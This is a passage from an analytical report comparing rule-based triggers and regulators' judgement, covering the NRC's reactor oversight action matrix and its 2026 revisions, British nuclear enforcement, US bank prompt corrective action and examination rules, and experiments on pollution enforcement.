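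Other figures suggest that most of this improvement is real. King found that the yearly number of accident precursors, which are events or faults that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage, had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and the NRC has kept the criteria for them fairly constant. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half their rate in the ROP's first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. King also attributes much of the fall in findings worse than Green to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. This drift is favourable, and the NRC's risk calculation can account for it because staff work out the danger afresh for each plant. None of this shows that the matrix caused the improvement, since licensees also improved their maintenance and equipment over those years.

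The record on consistency is weaker at the bottom of the scale. The NRC's regional offices used to document very different numbers of Green findings, and the gap peaked in 2013. That September the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for an analysis of the differences. The NRC later gave its inspectors more guidance and training, and the regions' numbers moved closer together. But it held the training only once, in 2015, and some inspectors have since left and others have joined. NRC surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023 continued to raise concerns about how inspectors decided that a problem was more than minor.

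King's figures show that the number of Green findings depended heavily on the inspectors. Self-revealed findings fell by roughly 25% to 50% over 20 years. Findings that NRC inspectors identified fell much more sharply between 2015 and 2020 and then rose again. Plants are unlikely to have improved and relapsed that quickly, and King attributes the low point in 2020 to Covid-19 disrupting inspections. Green findings don't move a plant along the matrix, so most of this noise didn't affect the NRC's response. Findings worse than Green get a more thorough review, and King considers their ratings more consistent. The NRC therefore seems to have achieved consistency mainly where it spends a lot of staff time on each case.

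Davis-Besse is the best-known failure. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years, yet the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer. The NRC later issued a Red finding and kept the plant under a special oversight panel for about three years. The finding was of little use as a warning, because the matrix can respond only to a problem that somebody has already found and rated.

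The NRC designed the ROP on the assumption that a plant with poor management or a weak safety culture would also produce serious findings or indicators. Davis-Besse cast doubt on this, so the agency started paying more attention to causes that many small findings share, such as human error or a failure to fix known problems. It calls these "cross-cutting issues". They don't change a plant's column, but they can widen an inspection that the matrix already requires.

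The case for any aggregation rule depends on whether small findings predict larger problems, and the NRC's own reviews disagree on this. A 2014 review concluded that these shared causes were not a precursor to declining performance. A later review of safety culture, which Gavrilas cites, found a statistically significant association, with plants that had enough related findings at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 and nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor within the next year. The NRC had raised its threshold between the two reviews, so they may have covered different groups of plants. The later result makes it hard to dismiss an accumulation of minor findings, but it doesn't show that a heavier response would have prevented the decline.

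### How many Whites make a Yellow

The ROP originally placed a plant with two White inputs in one cornerstone in the same column as a plant with one Yellow. NRC staff later examined this rule and found no documented technical basis for treating the two as equal. Using risk modelling and past inspection reports, they decided that three Whites were closer to one Yellow, and the NRC raised the number from two to three in 2016.

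A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The White band runs from 1 to 10 in a million, with a midpoint of about 3.2 on a logarithmic scale. Two findings at that midpoint add up to 6.3 in a million and three to 9.5, just below the 10 at which Yellow begins. But three such findings match only the mildest Yellow, and it would take ten to equal one in the middle of the Yellow band. Adding them up also assumes that the faults did not affect each other. If a pump and its backup are out of action at the same time, the danger can be much greater than the sum.

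In June 2025, Gavrilas recommended that accumulated White findings no longer move a plant into Column 3. Gavrilas argued that each White finding should get a response suited to its own risk, as a Green finding does, and that staff could use the time saved on other oversight. The paper also cited a 2024 act of Congress and a May 2025 presidential order that pressed the NRC to match its effort more closely to risk. Since no plant had reached Column 3 through White inputs in ten years, the change seemed unlikely to hide many declining plants. Gavrilas acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 too long, and suggested that officials could use a deviation in such a case.

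Commissioner Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same ten years, arguing that the absence of such cases might mean the programme was working as intended. Crowell thought three White findings in one area suggested a decline that needed more oversight. Commissioner Nieh, who has since become chairman, supported the change. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, said that the ROP "was not designed to be a predictive program", and expected the resident inspectors, who work at the plants full-time, to notice a decline and raise it with the licensee.

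The ten years in which nobody triggered the rule are weaker evidence for either side than they seem. The rule became harder to trigger in 2016, which may explain part of the record. It may also be deterring licensees from collecting a third White finding, or it may be irrelevant, and the NRC has no comparison group to tell which. Dropping the rule saves very little inspection time directly, because the NRC hardly ever carried out the inspections it required. Crowell's position looks somewhat stronger on this narrow point, because the saving is small and the later review of shared causes gives some reason to think that accumulation matters.

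Nieh's reliance on resident inspectors also shifts the decision from the matrix to individual judgement. An experienced inspector may well spot trouble before three findings accumulate, but the public can't look up a conversation with a plant manager as it can a plant's column in the matrix. Deviating from the matrix also requires approval from the top of the agency. Officials had to justify a milder response to three Whites under the old rule, whereas now they have to justify a stronger one.

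The other change is that White findings no longer count in the matrix if licensees identify them themselves. Gavrilas estimated that licensees had identified about 20% of the White findings in the ten years, although it isn't always clear from old inspection reports who found the fault. The aim is to encourage licensees to look for problems before a safety system has to work in an emergency. The NRC already made a similar exception for some old design errors that a licensee found in a voluntary review.

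This is a reasonable incentive, because a firm that expects punishment for every discovery has less reason to search. Crowell supported it too. But licensees already have a duty to find such faults, the follow-up is smaller, and staff may now spend time arguing with a licensee about who found a problem first. A fault is also just as dangerous when its owner discovers it. The credit makes more sense as a reward for searching than as a judgement on the state of the plant, but the matrix uses the same column for both.

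*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the Commission's approval of both changes on 26 January 2026. The Commission told staff to define a licensee-identified White finding clearly. It also adopted Crowell's condition that data should support any later cuts to inspections. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) added the new rules to the manual on 14 May.

### Three White findings under the old and new rules

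A hypothetical plant has three faults in the systems that would stop an accident. A resident inspector finds a badly maintained diesel generator, which raised the core damage frequency by 4 in a million. A pump fails during a test, adding 3 in a million. The licensee's own engineers then discover an incorrectly set relay, which added another 5 in a million. All three findings are White and open at the same time.

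| Rules | Who found the faults | Column | Extra NRC inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | Normally irrelevant | 3, from the second finding | Larger inspection of causes and extent |
| 2016 to May 2026 | Normally irrelevant | 3, from the third finding | The same |
| Since May 2026 | The licensee found only the relay fault | 2 | Smaller inspection of the generator and pump faults, and a routine sample for the relay |
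| Since May 2026 | The licensee found all three | 1 | Routine sample only |

Under the previous rules, NRC inspectors would have checked for themselves whether similar faults existed elsewhere in the plant and whether its safety culture had contributed. Now the licensee does most of this work. Because the generator and pump faults both count as White inputs in the same cornerstone, the licensee has to analyse their common causes, and the NRC reviews that analysis. The relay isn't an input, so the manual doesn't clearly require the licensee to include it.

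The total increase in risk is 12 in a million. If one fault had caused all of it, the finding would have been Yellow and the plant would be in Column 3. The new matrix therefore responds more strongly to one fault than to three that add up to the same risk, although three separate faults are arguably better evidence of poor maintenance throughout the plant.

The earlier rules would also have moved the plant into Column 4 if its condition had lasted more than five quarters and it had then received another White input in any cornerstone. Officials departed from this type of rule at Perry and Monticello. The current manual's criteria for Column 4 include only Yellow and Red inputs, so the NRC has removed a rule that its own officials had found too harsh, along with the matrix's main provision for moderate problems that never get fixed.

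### Fewer inspections, fewer findings

On 25 March 2026, two months after it changed the matrix, the Commission voted to cut the inspections that supply the matrix's inputs. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this decision, together with changes from 2025 and proposed security changes, reduces routine inspection hours by 38%. King says a typical two-reactor site previously required 2,012 hours a year, so about 1,250 would remain. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying that the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety.

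Some of the savings come from merging overlapping inspections. Others come from inspecting fewer items. Fire protection inspections, for instance, will cover 12 to 20 areas of a plant instead of 16 to 24. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the Commission also wants regional inspection staff to be able to work on licensing as the agency moves resources there.

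A matrix based on findings treats an undiscovered problem as no problem. If the NRC inspects less, some plants will look better without being safer, as happened with Green findings in 2020. About two-thirds of the serious findings in Gavrilas' sample came from events, licensees' reports or the annual sample, so smaller routine inspections may have little effect on findings of that kind. NRC inspections produced the rest, in security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, where the effect should be greater.

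For example, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that two cycles of inspections since 2022 had found hundreds of deficiencies in plants' cybersecurity. The NRC has meanwhile lengthened the cycle from two years to three, so inspectors can now take a year longer to notice a weakness that begins just after an inspection.

Aggregation rules are especially sensitive to missed findings. Suppose a plant has three White-level faults, and the NRC has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It finds all three about 51% of the time. If the chance for each falls to 60%, it finds all three only about 22% of the time. A cut that makes the NRC miss twice as many faults would therefore reduce the number of such plants that trigger a three-finding rule by more than half. The NRC has ended that rule for White findings, but Column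 4 still depends on a count of Yellow findings.

Critics have concentrated on security. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported that NRC staff proposed cutting routine security inspection hours by about half. In April, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected to the NRC's decision to phase out NRC-led mock terrorist attacks, which had tested the guards at every operating plant every three years. Its *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) linked the decision to growing interference by the Trump administration in the agency's safety standards. The NRC defends its cuts overall by arguing that licensees now have strong security practices and a record that justifies a lighter burden. But that record comes partly from the inspections the NRC is reducing, and fewer independent tests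 will make it harder to notice if the practices get worse.

King's case for the cuts is stronger on reactor equipment, because there it relies mainly on accident precursors, emergency shutdowns, and serious findings and indicators. Several of these show up without an inspector looking, so they could still reveal a mistake after the cuts. But they appear late, and Davis-Besse had no accident before workers found the cavity.

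The NRC has also loosened the checks on the process itself. It suspended its annual self-assessment report to the commissioners for 2024 because Congress had required a similar review, according to Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2024*. Safford's memorandum directs staff to revise the rules so that they only have to notify the Commission of ROP changes that used to need its approval. This will make the matrix quicker to update, but a future proposal like the one on White findings might not produce a published vote and dissent.

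### The British alternative

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which was part of HSE until 2014, uses a version of HSE's enforcement management model. An NRC official adds up a plant's inputs to find its column in the action matrix, whereas an ONR inspector starts with a single failure and its "risk gap", the distance between the actual risk and the legal standard. The model's initial suggested action depends on this gap and on how firmly established the standard is.

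The inspector then adjusts for the duty holder, the firm with the legal responsibility. A history of similar failures, earlier warnings, a deliberate attempt to save money or low confidence in the management can justify stronger action, while a good record can justify milder action. Finally, the inspector considers strategic factors, such as the public interest, the effect on other firms and whether the proposed action will achieve what the regulator wants.

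If the invented plant were in Britain, the inspector would assess the generator, the pump and the relay separately. By the third failure, the first two would be on the licensee's record and could lead to a stronger response. The inspector would therefore still aggregate the failures, but by judging whether they were related. The inspector could identify poor maintenance after two failures, or decide that three had nothing in common. An American official applying the old rule had to treat related and unrelated failures alike or request a deviation.

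This flexibility would have been useful in several of the NRC's 23 deviations. The doubts about working conditions at Salem and Hope Creek, for example, concerned management's conduct, which British inspectors consider directly. The NRC departed from its table to deal with them. But two British inspectors may reasonably disagree about how much confidence a management deserves, and outsiders can't predict the response by counting findings. A licensee with experienced managers may also make a better impression than its equipment justifies, much as Davis-Besse did.

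The British method is also harder for each inspector to apply. The NRC can concentrate its risk specialists on the few findings that look worse than Green, and then almost anyone can read the resulting column of the action matrix. An ONR inspector has to judge the risk, the firm's character and the wider consequences in the same case, with a manager's review as the main check. That is easier for a regulator with few sites and inspectors who know them well, but a firm's good reputation is also most likely to influence the result under those conditions.

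## The banking record of capital triggers beside supervisors' judgement

US bank regulators, like British nuclear inspectors, weigh a firm's management and record when deciding how to respond to a problem. Since 1991, federal law has also required them to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Both methods apply to the same banks, so researchers can compare which one reacts first and which one leads to action.

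Congress introduced the capital triggers after supervisors' discretion had produced poor results. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) looked at 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. The regulators had a wide choice of enforcement actions but preferred to work with banks informally. In about half of the cases, this neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of its problems. GAO concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, although regulators may have used them on banks that were easier to turn round.

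GAO wanted "tripwires" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. The law Congress passed later that year relied mainly on capital triggers instead.

### Prompt corrective action

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and repaid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays insured depositors when a bank fails. Under prompt corrective action (PCA), regulators place each bank in one of five categories according to its capital ratios. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the ratios that applied from 1992 through the 2008 crisis:

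| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
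| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Further restrictions |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and total capital adds items such as loan loss reserves. The risk-based ratios divide capital by assets weighted by risk, while the leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by average total assets. A bank is placed in the category that matches its worst ratio. In GAO's example, a growing bank has a total risk-based ratio of 9% and a Tier 1 risk-based ratio of 6%, but is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is 3.5%.

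Regulators can also move a bank into a lower category than its ratios imply if they find it in an unsafe condition, after giving it notice and a chance of a hearing. This discretion can only strengthen the response, an arrangement that the arguments from drift and deterrence support. A companion provision required regulators to set standards for things other than capital, such as management, pay and the quality of loans. But regulators could choose whether to demand a plan from a bank that fell short, and GAO found that they had made little use of the provision.

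The weakness of a capital trigger is that capital falls only when a bank records a loss. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $50 million of capital, all of it tangible equity, so its leverage ratio is 5%. Borrowers have stopped paying on $80 million of its loans, and the bank will lose 40% of that amount, $32 million. The ratio stays at 5% until the bank records the loss. The bank then has $18 million of capital against $968 million of assets, a ratio of about 1.9%, and drops from the top capital category to the bottom one in a single quarterly report. Real banks usually build up reserves against bad loans in stages, so the fall tends to be less abrupt, but the order of events is the same.

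### Ratings, private demands and public orders

Examiners can mark a bank down before its capital falls. They visit banks and rate them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known together as CAMELS. They also give each bank a composite rating. Examiners can give extra weight to whatever matters most at that bank, so the composite isn't an average. A composite of 1 or 2 counts as satisfactory, while a 4 or 5 puts the bank on a list of problem banks.

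When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a private demand that the bank's board correct it. Regulators can also take informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding with the board, which they neither publish nor enforce with sanctions. Formal actions, which are public and enforceable, include cease-and-desist orders, fines, the removal of managers and the loss of deposit insurance.

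Regulators told GAO that they typically took informal action when a bank's composite rating fell to 3 and formal action when it fell to 4. This pattern resembles a graduated response, but PCA did not require it.

### Which came first in the 2008 crisis

Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest capital categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 failed without triggering PCA. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the law's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that didn't trigger PCA. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, PCA was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

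The triggers often left little time for repair. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the 270, 40% skipped the first of the three categories and entered PCA as significantly or critically undercapitalised. A joint review by the banking regulators' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had applied PCA appropriately. It blamed the speed of the downturn and PCA's reliance on capital.

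Loan quality gave an earlier warning. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, nonperforming loans (mainly loans with overdue payments) and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones. Supervisors had also put 82.5% of a group of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards on a watch list within the two years before failure. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

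But many banks then went a long time without any enforcement action. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no action outside PCA until their last 180 days, and 28% received none until their last 90. These shares fell to about 22% and 8% for later failures, so regulators did speed up during the crisis. Three of GAO's case studies show how differently the two methods could work:

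| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put on watch list | December 2007 | December 2007 | September 2009 |
| Composite rating of 4 or worse | December 2008 | July 2008 | October 2009 |
| First enforcement action outside PCA | June 2009 | August 2008 | August 2009 |
| First capital trigger | September 2009 | September 2009, in the lowest category | March 2009 |
| Failed by March 2011 | Yes | Yes | No |

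At Bank A, supervisors noticed a problem 21 months before the capital trigger but took 18 of those months to act. At Bank B, they acted more than a year before the trigger, and the bank failed anyway. At Bank C, by contrast, capital fell below the limit about five months before regulators took any other action. GAO chose these cases for variety, so they can't show how common each pattern was. Together with the larger samples, though, they support the conclusion that a trigger can't take effect until its indicator shows a problem, and that supervisors can see the problem earlier but still act late.

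The 631-day figure is an uncertain measure of how much earlier supervisors saw the trouble, because it comes from banks that failed, and a watch list also includes banks that recover. In GAO's comparison of ratings, the banks that failed without triggering PCA had an average composite of 2.13, against 1.75 for healthy banks. The typical bank in the failed group was therefore rated slightly worse, but still satisfactory. Most failed banks later skipped the composite rating of 3, typically falling from 2 to 4 in one quarter, so an official who took no action on a 2 was not ignoring an obvious warning.

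PCA also had benefits that don't show up in a count of failed banks. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the triggers, the kind of deterrence Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts. Regulators also said the closure deadline helped state officials resist pressure to keep a failing bank open, and led to higher bids by giving potential buyers time to inspect the bank's assets.

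### An earlier trigger

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted some change to PCA. They most favoured adjusting the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, raising all the thresholds, or adding another indicator such as loan quality. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) also argued for using the nonperforming asset coverage ratio as an early-warning measure that a bank's depositors could track.

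An earlier trigger will flag more healthy banks. In GAO's model, the average bank had about a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. Suppose a new trigger flagged 80% of the banks that were going to fail and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 banks, it would flag about 22 of the 28 that would fail and 97 that would survive, so fewer than one in five flagged banks would fail. Closing a bank on that evidence would be absurd, but requiring an inspection within a month would be reasonable. An early indicator can therefore justify a mild mandatory response, with severe measures reserved for later, more reliable signs.

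### The same bank under two examiners

The crisis record shows delay but not whether different officials would have judged the same bank alike. State-chartered banks provide a good test, because state and federal examiners take turns inspecting them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings the two gave the same bank. The law sets the timing of the rotation, so a federal examiner doesn't arrive because the bank has got worse. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, examined every 12 or 18 months.

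Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Both groups used the same CAMELS scale, so a shared scale wasn't enough to produce consistent ratings. In this report's terms, the gap is a difference in bias between two agencies. It doesn't include the noise among examiners within each agency, which would add to the inconsistency.

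A rating gap alone can't show whether the states were too lenient or the federal examiners too harsh. But the abstract of a 2013 version of the study, by Agarwal and colleagues, reports that a state regulator's relative leniency towards a bank predicted severe distress there later. This suggests that many of the downgrades the states didn't make would have been justified. The rotation could also make a missed problem expensive. If a bank starts to deteriorate just after a federal examination and the state examiner overlooks it, federal examiners may not return until two or three years after their last visit.

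The reasons for the gap are less settled. In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states. The 2013 version instead pointed to how much regulators cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and funding. It found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. If the later explanation is right, more staff might help, but stricter ethics rules would do little.

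The study also found that banks reported more nonperforming loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. This complicates the comparison between triggers and judgement, because a capital ratio depends partly on whether an examiner makes the bank admit that a loan has gone bad. A lenient examiner can therefore delay the capital trigger as well as the discretionary response.

### Silicon Valley Bank

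Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors with balances above the insurance limit withdrew their money. The bank held many long-term bonds, which had lost value as interest rates rose.

A capital trigger is badly suited to failures in which depositors flee a bank with unrecorded losses. For example, a bank might have $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, including $40 billion in ten-year bonds that pay 1.5% a year. If market rates rise to 4%, those bonds lose about 20% of their value, or $8.1 billion, which is more than the bank's entire capital. US accounting rules let a bank that intends to hold its bonds until they mature keep them on its books at cost, so its reported capital needn't change. Depositors who work this out have strong reason to withdraw their money, and the bank may have to sell the bonds to pay them and record the loss. GAO had reported the same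 weakness in 2011, when regulators said that banks with sudden liquidity problems often failed without triggering prompt corrective action (PCA).

A better choice of indicator might not have helped either. One of GAO's predictors of failure in the 2008 crisis was a shortage of securities, because a bank can usually sell securities quickly to raise cash. By that measure, a bank full of long-term bonds would have looked safer than average in 2023. But the 2008 data came from a crisis of bad loans, and the indicator's relationship to the danger had changed by 2023. An AI regulator that bases its triggers on past incidents could make the same mistake.

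The Federal Reserve (2023), Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own part in the bank's failure. It blamed the bank's board and managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did identify. According to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*, the review also found that supervisors were too slow to act once the problems became clear. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, said supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

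The review also blamed changes in policy. KQED reported its view that a less assertive supervisory culture had let problems fester. In 2019, the Fed had also relaxed its rules for all but the largest banks, which reduced the capital and liquidity that the bank had to hold. The review concluded that higher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, but "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

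This part of the review is open to doubt. Barr had replaced the official who oversaw the 2019 changes, so the review's criticism fell partly on his predecessor. *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argued that the third main cause was inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises, not the looser regulation. The admission of slow enforcement is more credible, because the Fed had no obvious reason to exaggerate it and because it matches what GAO found in 1991 and 2011.

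### Narrowing what examiners may demand

In August 2026, two of the three federal bank regulators restricted their examiners' discretion: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Their rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), takes effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The third regulator, the Federal Reserve, didn't join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

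The rule covers two levels of response. An "unsafe or unsound practice", which can justify a formal order, must now depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have materially harmed the bank's finances or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. An MRA requires a lower probability of harm: examiners can issue one if they could reasonably expect the harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of banking law, though the agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or those involving self-dealing.

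The agencies can require a bank to correct a violation of banking law even if it leads to neither an MRA nor an enforcement action. Any other weakness that falls short of the MRA standard becomes at most a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. Examiners can't demand a plan, track whether the bank does anything, or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it several times. They can issue an MRA only if the bank or its environment changes enough that the weakness meets the standard.

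The rule is far from a fixed matrix. Some commenters asked for tables based on banks' size and complexity, or for numerical definitions of "likely" and "material". The agencies refused, saying that a table might inappropriately limit examiners' judgement and that numbers would give a false sense of precision. The rule therefore mainly restricts the screening of findings, the first of a regulator's four decisions. Examiners still judge how serious a risk is, and the agencies choose the response.

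Supporters argue that examiners spent too much of their own and banks' time on policies, procedures and documents. One commenter told the agencies that a high percentage of findings concerned nonfinancial risks, and another that MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision Unsafe and Unsound Final Rule* describes the problem as examiners overextending their discretion. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year. The rule requires examiners to base these findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning", which should make appeals easier for banks.

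Opponents reply that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that once harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. They also worry about risks that are improbable but very damaging. The agencies answer that an MRA can come earlier than a formal finding. They say the new standard could have dealt with the risks at Silicon Valley Bank, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. The OCC admits that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank failure, but considers this unlikely.

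The agencies' claim about Silicon Valley Bank is plausible but doesn't answer the Fed's main criticism of its own supervisors, which was that they identified weaknesses and then failed to get them fixed. The new rule covers in detail when examiners may raise a concern but includes very little on how soon they must escalate it. It even makes escalation a little harder, because a bank's failure to correct an MRA isn't in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. Examiners with fewer minor findings to handle might have more time to pursue the serious ones, but that depends on how the agencies use the time. The FDIC began clearing older findings before the rule was final. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* reported that the agency told examiners in a December 2025 memo to restructure or close findings to match the new focus.

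When the agencies proposed the rule, they also suggested that any downgrade to a composite rating of 3 or worse should come with an MRA or an enforcement action. This would have tied a mandatory response to an examiner's judgement instead of to capital, and might have shortened the delays that GAO found. It could also have lengthened them, since an examiner who couldn't meet the new standard for an MRA might have been unable to downgrade the bank. The agencies left the idea out of the final rule, which they considered beyond its scope. A separate proposal to revise the CAMELS ratings is still pending.

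## Experiments and natural experiments on enforcement and judgement

The nuclear and banking records lack a comparison group, so researchers cannot test how the 2008 crisis would have unfolded with earlier triggers, or how the NRC's reactors would have performed under a different matrix. Researchers have come closer to such tests in other fields, mainly pollution control and criminal sentencing, by randomising part of a regulator's work or studying a sudden change in how it operates.

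### Choosing whom to inspect

Officials of the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in India, decide which factories to inspect and how to respond to the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran a field experiment with the board that limited officials' choice of which factories to inspect. They randomly split 960 plants into two equal groups. In one group, they doubled the inspection rate and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. In the other, officials chose inspections as before.

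The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, and the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) makes it unlikely that this was because officials ignored the additional reports. The officials who decided whether to act did not know which group a report came from, and a statistical check found no sign that they treated the two groups differently. About one plant in eight closed in each group, so the extra scrutiny did not drive plants out of business.

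The more likely reason is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose, and the board was more likely to act on extreme violations. At any given stage of its dealings with a plant, the board left the plant alone about 80% of the time if the last reading was up to twice the legal limit, and about 70% of the time if it was more than five times the limit. Many random visits therefore produced reports that were unlikely to lead to action.

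Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of the board and the plants to the experiment to estimate the value of letting the board choose which plants to inspect. In the model, half the plants get less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten. The simulations suggest that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

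They also found that the board had poor information about pollution. Even with poor information, an official's judgement can beat random selection. Suppose 10 plants out of 100 are badly over the limit. Thirty random visits will reach three of them on average. An official whose hunches are right 30% of the time will reach nine with the same number of visits, but will still spend 21 visits on the wrong plants, so better monitoring would help a great deal.

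The factor of three comes from the model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result. It also compares officials with random selection, which is a very weak benchmark. The experiment didn't test a formula that ranked plants by industry, size and past readings, which would use much of what the officials know. The board prescribed an inspection frequency, but in the year before the experiment about 40% of the plants received fewer visits than required. Some of those missed visits were probably due to sensible targeting, and some may have been due to a shortage of staff.

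The experiment also didn't vary how the board responded to what inspectors found. In one case in the supplement, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008, but the board didn't order it to close until January 2009. The plant installed new equipment 16 days later. Further inspections led to a second closure order in May, which the board lifted in June after the plant changed its production process.

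### Fitting the penalty to the firm

Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied how regulators in California penalise water pollution. They used records of violations from 2000 to 2014 at 228 plants that treat household sewage. Nine regional boards enforce the rules. Their staff calculate each penalty by a written method that starts with the severity of the violation, then adjusts for factors such as intent, past conduct and ability to pay. The board members can change the result, and the final amount differed from the staff's figure in 24% of penalty actions between 2009 and 2015.

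On paper, California limits this discretion with an automatic minimum penalty. A plant must pay at least $3,000 for every serious violation, which means exceeding a discharge limit by 20% or 40%, depending on the pollutant. The same minimum applies to lesser violations if they occur four or more times within six months.

Within four years, the boards had penalised only 42% of the qualifying violations from 2000 to 2002. The state introduced a computer system to track violations in 2005 and set up a central enforcement office in 2006, and the share then roughly doubled. The average penalty imposed hardly changed. Qualifying violations fell from 1.39 per plant per quarter to 1.10, and Kang and Silveira still found an improvement after allowing for weather and plant upgrades. For years, the boards had left many mandatory penalties unimposed because they lacked the means to process them. When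 they did penalise a violation from 2005, the first penalty still took more than two and a half years on average.

Kang and Silveira used these changes to estimate what compliance costs each plant and how much weight each regulator gives to clean water. They attribute most of the variation in penalties for apparently similar violations to differences in the plants' costs. If all regulators had the same preferences, the spread in how strictly they treated plants would shrink by only 11%.

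They then simulated two limits on discretion. One put all plants on the same penalty schedule. The other set a constant penalty per violation, so plants with many violations no longer paid more for each one. Violations fell by about 6% under both, but total penalties rose. Keeping each plant's compliance at its current level with a constant rate would raise total penalties by 10%. Under the common schedule, plants that posed a high threat to water quality would commit more violations.

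These results are less favourable to discretion than the study's abstract implies. Both limits reduce violations overall, so the case against them depends on how much weight one gives to the extra penalties and the shift towards more harmful plants. Concern about the penalties is reasonable here because local governments run these plants and local people presumably pay, but it would be less reasonable if a large technology company were paying.

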